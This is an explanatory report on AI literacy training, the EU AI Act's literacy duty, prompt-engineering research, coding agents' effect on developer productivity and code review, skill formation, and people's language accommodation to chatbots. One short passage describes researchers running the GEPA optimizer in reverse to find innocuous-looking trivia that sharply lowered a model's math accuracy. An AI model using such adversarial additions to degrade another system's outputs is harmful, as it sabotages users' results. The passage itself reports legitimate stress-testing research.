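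On the shoe task, graders gave the work an average of 4.38 out of 10 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4 and 5.86 with GPT-4 and training. On the brand task, 84 percent of consultants were right without AI, 71 percent with GPT-4 and 60 percent with GPT-4 and training. The trained consultants' recommendations were also rated the most coherent, so their mistakes may have been harder for a reader to notice.

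The 11-point gap between trained and untrained consultants on the brand task is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance. But the training clearly didn't protect consultants from GPT-4's mistakes. It covered how to get good work out of GPT-4, which is a different skill from noticing when GPT-4 is wrong. Newer models may well solve this task, but users of any model can have the same problem with tasks that model can't do.

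### A workshop for school students

Training that includes practice in judging answers has had somewhat better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 students aged 13 to 15 at a French school, 76 of whom attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

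Two days later, all the students used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and three of the six prompts left out important information. Students who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5 percent of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7 percent for the others. After accepting an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.9 percent for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, but their final scores were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

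The school timetable determined which classes attended, and the researchers had no measure of the students' earlier ability in science. They also excluded 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test. The results are weaker evidence than a randomized trial would provide, and two days is too soon to know whether the habits last. Clerc and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI literacy intervention did not reduce students' over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

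### Confidence is a poor measure of training

Organizations often judge a course by asking people how much they learned. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people played the part of a language model in training and afterward rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for a control group. They may have learned something, but a higher self-rating doesn't show that they would catch more wrong answers.

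In the French school, students' ratings of their familiarity with ChatGPT, their trust in it and its usefulness had almost no correlation with their scores (*r* = 0.01). The workshop changed what students did but hardly changed these ratings. The questionnaire was not validated for their age group, which may partly explain these results.

Overconfidence matters most when people decide how carefully to check a tool's output by how confident they feel. Someone who leaves a course believing they can spot errors may stop looking up answers, and will then get less of the feedback that could correct that belief. A test that includes outputs known to be wrong takes more work to prepare than a questionnaire, but it can reveal overconfidence before the person starts relying on the tool.

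### The duty of AI literacy in EU law

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act covers providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them at work. Its original text, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), required both to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. This duty took effect in February 2025.

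Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* explains that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to replace the duty with encouragement. The European Parliament voted to keep an obligation, and the final law is a compromise. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amending regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026.

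Organizations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", according to the text reproduced in *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. They must still consider what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. But the text now explicitly exempts organizations from guaranteeing any particular level of literacy in any individual. They must make a suitable effort, but an employee's failure to learn is not in itself a breach.

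The duty applies to organizations of every size and covers general-purpose chatbots. MuchSkills' *The EU just started enforcing AI Act Article 4* (2026), a blog post from a software vendor, gives August 2, 2026, as the start date for supervision by national authorities.

### What counts as evidence of compliance

The law does not prescribe a course or require a certificate. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends that organizations record what their training covered, how long it took and who attended. It also advises them to check whether the training met its goals and to repeat it when the systems or their uses change. The regulator warns that a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm.

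An organization could meet much of this advice by keeping a good attendance list, but attendance is weak evidence that staff can use the tool safely. A hospital with an AI tool for reading mammograms would have more convincing evidence if it recorded the version of the tool, the staff who use it, the errors that the training covered, and how often staff accepted right and wrong suggestions before and after training. Testing staff again some months later would show whether the improvement lasted.

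Article 4 doesn't require such tests. But because it no longer requires a sufficient level of literacy, a poor test result doesn't show that an organization broke the rule. From that result, the organization learns which lessons to change, or that the tool itself needs changing.

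## Learning to write instructions for language models

Someone who can tell a right answer from a wrong one still has to get a useful answer out of the model. A prompt is the text that a user gives a language model, and OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* defines the skill as writing instructions that consistently produce what the user needs. This involves stating the goal, along with the context that only the user has, and learning what wording and layout happen to work with a particular model. Forecasts that prompting will soon be unnecessary are much more plausible for learning the wording and layout than for stating the goal.

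### One request, two kinds of work

Suppose the manager of a dental clinic types "Write a phone message about our holiday closure." The prompt leaves out the dates, the emergency number, and the fact that speech software will read the message aloud, so the model has to leave blanks or guess. In a better prompt, the manager gives the dates and the number, explains that most people who call during a closure are in pain, and asks for a message under 30 seconds.

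Explaining the reason for an instruction also helps. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* compares an instruction never to use ellipses with one that explains that a text-to-speech engine can't pronounce them. A model told about the speech software may also avoid abbreviations and symbols, which a ban on ellipses would not cover.

All of this would help a temporary receptionist as much as a model, but models also have quirks that call for instructions a receptionist wouldn't need. If the model returns a heading and three bullet points, the manager may have to ask for a single paragraph. Anthropic recommends describing the format you want instead of forbidding the one you don't. If the manager pastes in a long closure policy, Anthropic recommends putting it above the request, with tags marking where it begins and ends. Another model might need different instructions.

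Anthropic also suggests showing the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task. If the colleague is confused, the model will be too. This is a good way to find missing context, but it won't reveal the model's quirks.

In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) investigated whether beginning programmers' prompts for code fail because of poor technical vocabulary or missing information. They changed only the vocabulary in students' prompts to see whether better wording would fix them, and separately analyzed the information the prompts contained. Missing information explained the failures better than poor vocabulary did.

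### How beginners went wrong in 2023

The best-known study of novice prompting, *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), is now mostly of historical interest. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues asked ten people without AI expertise to improve a chatbot that talked users through a recipe. The participants worked by trial and error, without systematic tests. They often considered a problem solved after an instruction worked in one conversation, and often dropped an instruction after it failed once. They also wrote instructions as they would for a person and avoided giving examples of good dialogue, although examples worked well with the GPT-3 model behind the chatbot.

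*How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) found similar trouble on a larger scale. The study's 120 beginning coders, from three institutions, struggled both to write prompts and to fix them when the code was wrong.

Writing to a model as if to a person is no longer much of a mistake. Anthropic now tells users to think of its model Claude as a brilliant new employee who doesn't know how the organization works. Examples still help show a format or tone, but they are needed less often. Judging a prompt by a single conversation is as risky as it was in 2023, because the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next.

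### Better models and better prompts

When a model improves, some of the benefit may come from people writing different prompts for it. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured this share in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023, they recruited 2,059 people online and analyzed the 1,893 who completed the task properly. Each person saw one of 15 target images and had 25 minutes to reproduce it by writing at least ten prompts for an image model. Participants earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was among the top fifth.

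The researchers randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden step in which GPT-4 rewrote every prompt. Participants didn't know which version they had. For each prompt, the researchers generated ten images and used the CLIP model to measure their average similarity to the target.

People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, or about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24 percent longer, with the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words were probably descriptive.

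The researchers ran each group's prompts on both models to separate the two causes. The table shows the change in similarity relative to DALL-E 2 users' prompts run on DALL-E 2.

| Prompts written by | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

The prompts that people wrote for DALL-E 2 scored 0.0084 higher on DALL-E 3, which is 51 percent of the total improvement. The rest came from the prompts that people wrote for DALL-E 3. Those prompts did not clearly improve results on DALL-E 2 (*p* = 0.56), so people had learned how much description the new model could use rather than simply becoming better at describing pictures.

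Changed prompts probably helped, but their share of the gain could be much smaller or larger than the estimated half. Their estimated effect was 0.0079 with a *p*-value of 0.024, which implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015. The experiment also covers only one upgrade of one kind of model.

Weaker performers gained more than stronger ones from the better model itself, but the researchers found no clear difference in how much the two groups gained from changing their prompts. People adapted their prompts within a single session, without training.

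Automatic rewriting by GPT-4 removed 58 percent of DALL-E 3's advantage (95 percent confidence interval 40 to 76). Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or changed the meaning. GPT-4 received the participant's prompt but not the target image. It could therefore add details, but it could not identify which ones were missing or check whether its additions were accurate.

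### Software that writes prompts

An automatic prompt optimizer tests its revisions instead of rewriting a prompt once and hoping for the best. A recent example is GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe in *GEPA*. A developer gives it a starting prompt, a set of example tasks and a metric that scores each output from 0 to 1. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose an existing prompt and run it on a small batch of tasks.
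2. Give a language model the prompt, a transcript of what happened, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message. The model proposes a revised prompt.
3. Run the revised prompt on the same batch, and discard it if the average score hasn't risen.
4. Score a successful revision on a separate set of tasks and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the separate set.

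A prompt optimizer that revises only its best prompt so far tends to get stuck, because a different approach may start out worse and end up better. GEPA therefore chooses among all the prompts that score highest on at least one task, favoring those that do so on many. On four benchmarks with a small model, Qwen3 8B, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best prompt.

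One starting prompt told the model only to turn a question and a summary into a search query. GEPA expanded it into a page of advice on finding what the first search had missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of one parish and the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2, a leading earlier optimizer, raised it to 58.7. Prompts that GEPA developed using Qwen3 8B, when used unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini, raised its average to 62.0. Since about three-quarters of the gain carried over to a model from another company, most of the useful content in the prompts was probably about the tasks rather than specific to one model.

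Wording can still matter a great deal. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions that would make a prompt worse. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins lowered GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition math problems from 76 to 10 percent. The model usually ended its response with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of its answer. An ordinary user is unlikely to write such a prompt, but the failure would be hard to predict from reading it.

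GEPA automates much of the search for good wording, but someone still has to choose the tasks and the metric. The clinic manager has one message to write and no scored examples. If the manager had a metric that rewarded only brevity, an optimizer could learn to leave out the emergency number.

### Whether the old tricks still work

Two of the best-known prompting techniques are few-shot prompting, which includes worked examples, and chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to reason step by step. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested these and two variants against a plain request, using 218 Python programming tasks and three pairs of older and newer models.

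The techniques helped GPT-4o less than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and sometimes made it perform worse. The newer Qwen model still benefited substantially from examples, and the results for Mistral were mixed. The Mistral pair also compared a small model with one many times larger, so the difference could come from size as well as age. The study is reasonable evidence that no single list of tricks works for every model, but these models are now old, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

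*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) reports on a prompt that went from helpful to harmful. It told the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and not to use common sense. In one problem, a host needed 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't show up. GPT-4o allowed for the absent guests twice and got the cost wrong with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, but got it right with the strict one.

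On 100 problems with GPT-4o, the strict prompt scored 97 percent, compared with 93 percent for the step-by-step prompt. On 1,317 problems with GPT-5, it scored 94.0 percent, compared with 96.4 percent for the step-by-step prompt. Khan argues that the rules made the stronger model too literal. This explanation is plausible but weakly supported, because Khan ran each prompt only once per problem and the advantage with GPT-4o was only four problems. The GPT-5 version label is also dated well before that model's release, so it is unclear exactly what Khan tested.

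Politeness seems to have little effect on how accurately language models answer. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared very polite, neutral and very rude prompts on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Rude prompts generally produced slightly less accurate answers, but the differences were statistically significant only for a few humanities tasks, and never for Gemini. *Mind Your Tone* (2025) tested five tones on 50 questions with GPT-4o and concluded that it is unclear how phrasing affects the results.

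Telling a model that it is an expert has mixed results too. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) cites Zheng and colleagues, who found that such roles did not reliably improve answers to factual questions. Anthropic still recommends giving Claude a role, mainly to focus its behavior and tone. The finding and the advice can both be right, because a role can change how an answer reads without making it more accurate.

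### What developers now recommend

Developers' own tests cover newer models and support using shorter prompts. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80 percent of the standing instructions in its coding tool, Claude Code, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. One deleted rule limited Claude to almost no comments in code. Under its replacement, Claude is supposed to match the surrounding code, which allows long comments where they are useful.

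OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that shorter standing instructions raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent in a sample of internal coding tests and cut the amount of text processed by 41 to 66 percent. Both companies benefit if customers find their models easy to use, and neither gives enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. But the advice is easy to check. OpenAI recommends removing one group of instructions at a time and rerunning the same tests.

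Even a shorter prompt should state the goal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the outcome and letting the model choose how to reach it. OpenAI still asks developers to provide background knowledge, firm constraints, the conditions for success and the actions that need approval. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking* that the company's advice for everyday users also starts from the result.

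Models still have quirks, and some of these disappear and return. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, OpenAI put role definitions back at the top of its recommended prompt after people had dismissed them as outdated. Anthropic has nine guides for its recent models. Claude Opus 5 writes longer responses than earlier models, while Claude Fable 5.1 uses so little formatting that an old instruction against bullet points can remove structure the reader needs. Many of the quirks in these guides concern length, layout and how readily the model acts, which users can notice more easily than a drop in accuracy.

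### The case that prompting will become unnecessary

Users already need fewer prompting tricks, and prompt optimizers can find many of the remaining ones. A stronger claim is that users will not need to specify their goals in advance either. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 is better at inferring what a user wants and how much work they expect. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models made assumptions.

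People usually find it easier to answer a question than to anticipate it. The clinic manager may not think to mention the speech software, but can answer if the model asks who will read the message. An assistant with access to the clinic's calendar and phone system might not need to ask. Claude Code already saves relevant information from earlier work automatically. As models get access to more of a user's files and history, the user has less context that the model lacks.

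### The case that stating the goal will stay a human skill

Some of the context a model needs isn't in any file, and some of it doesn't exist yet. For example, the manager may not have decided whether to send callers to a competing clinic. A model can raise that question, but the manager has to answer it. Similarly, some clients give much better briefs than others, even to architects who are intelligent, experienced and good at asking questions.

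A model can ask only about gaps that it detects. In the image experiment, GPT-4 filled in details without detecting that they were wrong. Questions also take up the user's time, and OpenAI gives developers sample prompts that make GPT-6 ask fewer. One is an instruction to treat phrases such as "can you" and "help me" as requests to do the work. This is convenient for users who want the work done but annoys those who wanted advice. As models take on longer tasks, a wrong guess about the goal can waste more work.

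The two forecasts partly describe different skills. For ordinary requests, learning a model's quirks will probably matter less over time, especially if the product handles them without users noticing. The main disagreement is whether people who are good at explaining what they want will keep getting better results than others from a model that can ask questions and look things up.

### Results that would decide between them

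The formula that Jahani and colleagues use to motivate their experiment shows why one upgrade can't settle this:

quality = 1 − *e*^(−*θsx*)

Here *θ* is the model's capacity, *s* is the user's skill and *x* is the effort put into the prompt. If each unit of effort reduces the user's payoff by *k*, the best amount of effort is ln(*θs*/*k*) / (*θs*). This amount rises as the model improves until quality reaches about 63 percent, and then it falls, although the researchers write that it rises. With *k* at 0.1, raising *θs* from 0.15 to 0.25 increases the best amount from 2.7 to 3.7, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 reduces the best amount from 3.2 to 2.3. People may therefore write longer prompts for one new model and shorter prompts for a later one.

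In a useful experiment, researchers would give people a goal that the model cannot see, as Jahani and colleagues did, and randomly assign some of them to be trained in describing goals. Within both the trained and untrained groups, some people would use a model that works from the prompt alone, and others would use one that can ask questions and search relevant files. Researchers would score the results against the hidden goal and measure the time people spent answering questions.

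Evidence for the first forecast would be that training stopped helping once the model could ask questions and search, particularly if this also happened with long tasks and unfamiliar users. The second would be supported if trained people kept a clear advantage across several generations of models. Some tasks would have to require people to work out what they want as they go, because an experiment with a fixed target image doesn't test that part of the skill.

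## Reorganizing programming work around coding assistants

A developer who gives a task to an AI system has to state the goal and then fit the resulting code into software that other people also change. As AI tools have come to write more of the code, developers have put more effort into specifying tasks and checking the results.

Developers record a set of related changes as a commit. When a piece of work is ready, they open a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the project's main code. A release is a version that goes out to users.

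### From suggested lines to whole tasks

When GitHub Copilot launched in June 2022, a developer adding gift card payments to an online shop would plan the feature and start typing. Copilot would then suggest the next few lines, which the developer could judge in seconds.

From early 2025, developers could describe a feature to an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with some independence. The agent searched the project, edited several files and ran tests while the developer watched. In May 2025, GitHub introduced an agent that worked alone in the cloud and opened a pull request with its changes. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) calls the first kind of agent synchronous and the second asynchronous, although many tools now work both ways.

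A developer who delegates a whole feature, such as gift cards, to an agent has to make decisions earlier, including whether a card can pay for part of an order and what happens to the balance after a refund. The developer may also divide the work, so that the agent builds the payment step first and starts on refunds only after someone has checked that part.

Some instructions apply to every task, such as how to run the tests or which files to leave alone. Developers put these in a project instruction file, which the agent reads when it starts. GitHub holds about 1.1 million public files named AGENTS.md and 870,000 named CLAUDE.md, according to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026). The practice is common, but these counts don't measure the quality of the files.

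Experienced developers supervise coding agents rather than simply accepting what they produce. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 developers with 3 to 25 years of experience working on their own tasks. For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), researchers watched developers work with their usual agents and asked the developers to diagram how they supervised those agents.

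*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Most said that agents reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. The developers wanted agents to be reliable, bounded, observable and reversible before giving them more freedom. Reversibility is easy to achieve when an agent edits a separate copy of the shop's code, but harder when it can send real refunds to customers.

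Developers also use AI to review code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of respondents used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and between 13 and 23 percent let it write review comments on its own. But 89 percent checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid, so reviewers have some extra checking to do.

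### Early trials, and one that found a slowdown

The first experiments gave people short, standard tasks. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), 95 freelance programmers wrote a basic web server in JavaScript, and those with Copilot were about 56 percent faster. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task and estimated that AI cut their time by about 21 percent, with a wide confidence interval.

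METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, then tested experts on their own projects. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects where they had worked for an average of five years. The developers listed their tasks first, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. Listing the tasks first prevented developers from inflating the results by splitting their work into smaller pieces when they used AI.

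For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, developers expected on average to need 76 minutes with AI. Afterward, they estimated that it had taken 80 minutes, but it had actually taken 119.

Most of the developers used Cursor, an AI code editor, with models from early 2025, so the 19 percent slowdown is out of date. The gap between how fast they felt and how fast they worked is still a reason to be careful with surveys. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work, perhaps because they remembered the earlier result.

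### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the original developers' time by 18 percent (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new developers' time by 4 percent (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put them off. Between 30 and 50 percent held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Others worked on something else while an agent ran and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

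A reanalysis of the data fits this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers probably tended to hold back tasks like these.

A trial of this kind may also be biased in the other direction. If developers are out of practice at working by hand, they will be slower without AI than they once were, which makes AI look more helpful. The trial measures how much developers who have adapted to AI lose when it is taken away, which may differ from how much they gained when they first got it.

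### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limits on developers' use of AI tools.

Ten months later, it had roughly met the goal. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement itself changed little, but output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use.

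Not all of the doubling was due to AI. When He et al. compared developers only with colleagues in the same month, they estimated a gain of 46 percent at the April 2026 level of use. Two other methods gave average effects over the whole period of only 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

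The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller ones, as people may do when a company announces that it will count pull requests. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the data don't show how useful the extra code was, and spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

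### How review becomes the bottleneck

Imagine a team of four developers who each work 40 hours a week. A change takes six hours to write and two hours for a colleague to review, so the team finishes 20 changes a week. Agents then cut the writing time to two hours per change, including the time spent on instructions. The team has three obvious choices:

| Choice | Changes merged per week | Review time per change |
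|---|---|---|
| Keep 120 hours for writing and 40 for review | 20, with 40 more left waiting | 2 hours |
| Split the time equally | 40 | 2 hours |
| Keep the old split and review faster | 60 | 40 minutes |

The team writes changes three times as fast, but if it keeps its standard of review, its output only doubles. If the new changes are larger and take three hours each to review, the team can merge only 32 a week. Even if writing took no time, four people could review no more than 80 changes a week at two hours each.

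The company that He and colleagues studied faced the same problem. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviews also became less detailed, with the share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer falling from about 39 to 21 percent.

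Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterward, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but code that works today could still be hard to maintain. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for review as well as output, decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and track code that nobody reads.

In open-source AI projects, people may also be reviewing code less often when it shows signs of AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organizations and found that people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors probably caused most of it.

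### More code, but few more releases

Demirer and colleagues studied what happens after the code is written. Using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, they compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from one year earlier, because many developers in the same year could have been using AI undetected. The table shows the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents |
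|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

For all generations of tools together, including asynchronous agents, commits rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. Some of the rise in commits may have come from developers adopting a tool just as they got busy. To check, the researchers looked at Docker, a tool without AI. Developers who adopted it made 23 percent more commits, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of the rise.

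The researchers explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much while human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* measures how strongly the stage depends on the previous one, and *σ* measures how easily extra material can replace human effort. The researchers estimate that *σ* is about 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. If *θ* is 0.5, doubling the code raises output at the next stage by 21 percent, and ten times as much code raises it by 26 percent, which is almost the limit. The gain shrinks again at each later stage.

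A release can contain any amount of new work, so a 20 percent rise in releases doesn't mean users got only 20 percent more new work. But data from four app marketplaces also suggest that the gain for users was limited. Developers published more new apps overall from mid-2025, while total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks studied. A basic web server is self-contained and resembles a lot of code in models' training data, whereas the projects in METR's first trial averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. He et al. found the same contrast within one company, where adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in projects created since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, though the estimate for older projects was unreliable.

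The effect of experience is harder to isolate. Demirer and colleagues found much larger percentage gains for less active developers, partly because someone who normally makes one commit a week can easily double that. In a study by He and colleagues, junior and senior engineers had similar gains. Knowing a particular codebase well may matter more than years in the job, since someone who already knows the code has less to gain from an assistant that has to search through it.

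Who took part in each study also affects its estimate. METR's second trial lost many of the keenest AI users, which probably made its estimate too low. The two large observational studies measured people who had chosen to adopt AI, so their estimates may be too high.

The choice of measure can change the result even more. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its staff would have taken without AI, and got time savings of 1.5 to 13 times. METR calls this a soft upper bound. Such estimates run high, according to the research group Epoch AI, because engineers without AI would build less or build something different. For example, an agent might build a chart in ten minutes that would take an engineer two days by hand, but without the agent the engineer wouldn't have made the chart at all.

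### Whether developers improved or the models did

He and his colleagues interpret the slow growth in output as a sign that developers and the organization were adapting. They compare it to the spread of office computers, which brought gains only after companies had changed how they worked. But better models came out in the same months, which could also explain the growth. The researchers tested for a jump after each new model and found one just as large after a made-up release date, so they can't separate the two explanations with their data.

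Demirer and colleagues favor better models as the explanation for growing gains from coding assistants. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the gain leveled off for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Among early users of Copilot in 2022, when the underlying model stayed the same, the gain didn't grow at all. This is fairly good evidence that practice alone did little to increase the gain from autocomplete. Developers have more to learn with agents, such as how to divide a task and what to check, so practice may matter more there.

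### Learning a new library with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

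The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (*p* = 0.01) and was not reliably faster. The score gap was largest on questions about bugs. Programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors, compared with one for the group with AI, and some of these errors forced them to work out how Trio behaves.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

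| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix bugs repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
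| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked the AI for code could still learn if they also tried to understand it. Typing the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores. The groups were tiny, though, and people chose their own approach, so the best scorers may already have been more curious or more able.

The experiment covers one hour with one library, Trio, which no participant needed for their job. Anthropic, which supported the research, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Experienced programmers also scored lower with AI. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require less thought from the user, but they did not test this.

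According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI can improve people's immediate work while their later work without it stays the same or gets worse. The size of the effect depends heavily on how people use the AI.

### Whether the lost skills still matter

Programmers have given up skills before. Few can write the machine code that processors run, because compilers produce it for them, and hardly anyone misses the skill. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reports that engineers who use AI learn fewer programming languages, or learn them less deeply, and instead get better at designing software and directing agents. If an agent can look up the right command in a second, memorizing it is a poor use of time. Shen and Tamkin partly agree. They left code writing out of their quiz because a quick search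 or question can fix a syntax mistake.

Unlike a compiler, whose output programmers rarely have to check, an agent can misunderstand the task and produce code that runs without errors but refunds a gift card twice. To catch this, a reviewer has to read the code, understand the concepts behind it and trace the fault, which are the abilities the quiz tested.

Junior developers usually build these abilities by struggling with small problems. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most participants said learning with AI was shallower. Questions to senior colleagues about syntax and libraries had mostly disappeared, and those that remained were about business rules and system design. Juniors may therefore reach the more valuable questions sooner, but with less of the knowledge they need to understand the answers.

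AI may eventually review code well enough that debugging becomes as rare a skill as writing machine code. For now, a company that relies on AI reviewers still needs people who can tell when the AI misses something. Counting pull requests won't reveal a shortage of such people, because output can keep rising while they become scarcer. The company could check more directly by periodically giving junior developers code with known faults and counting how many they find without AI.

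## Measuring how people change their language for machines

Using AI can change how people speak and write. Linguistic accommodation is a speaker's shift toward a partner's words, grammar or pronunciation, or toward what the speaker thinks the partner will understand. When the partner is a machine, it helps to separate three changes. People may choose language they expect the system to understand, as they do deliberately when they write a prompt. They may repeat the system's words without noticing. They may also start to use its style when they talk or write to other people.

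Each kind of change in language needs its own measurement. To study how people try to be understood, researchers have them speak to both a machine and a person, or lead them to believe different things about the same partner. To study repetition, researchers count how often people use a word right after their partner has used it, and subtract how often they use it anyway. To find out whether a habit carries over, they test people after they have stopped talking to the machine, or track words over several years of unscripted speech.

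### A reuse rate and its baseline

Suppose a traveler sends a chatbot 100 replies, and 20 of them contain the word "itinerary". The chatbot had used that word in the message just before 30 of the replies, and 12 of those 30 contain it. The reuse rate is 40 percent (12 out of 30), which is 20 percentage points above the baseline of 20 percent (20 out of 100).

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, uses this measure:

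score = P(reply has the word, given that the previous message had it) − P(reply has the word)

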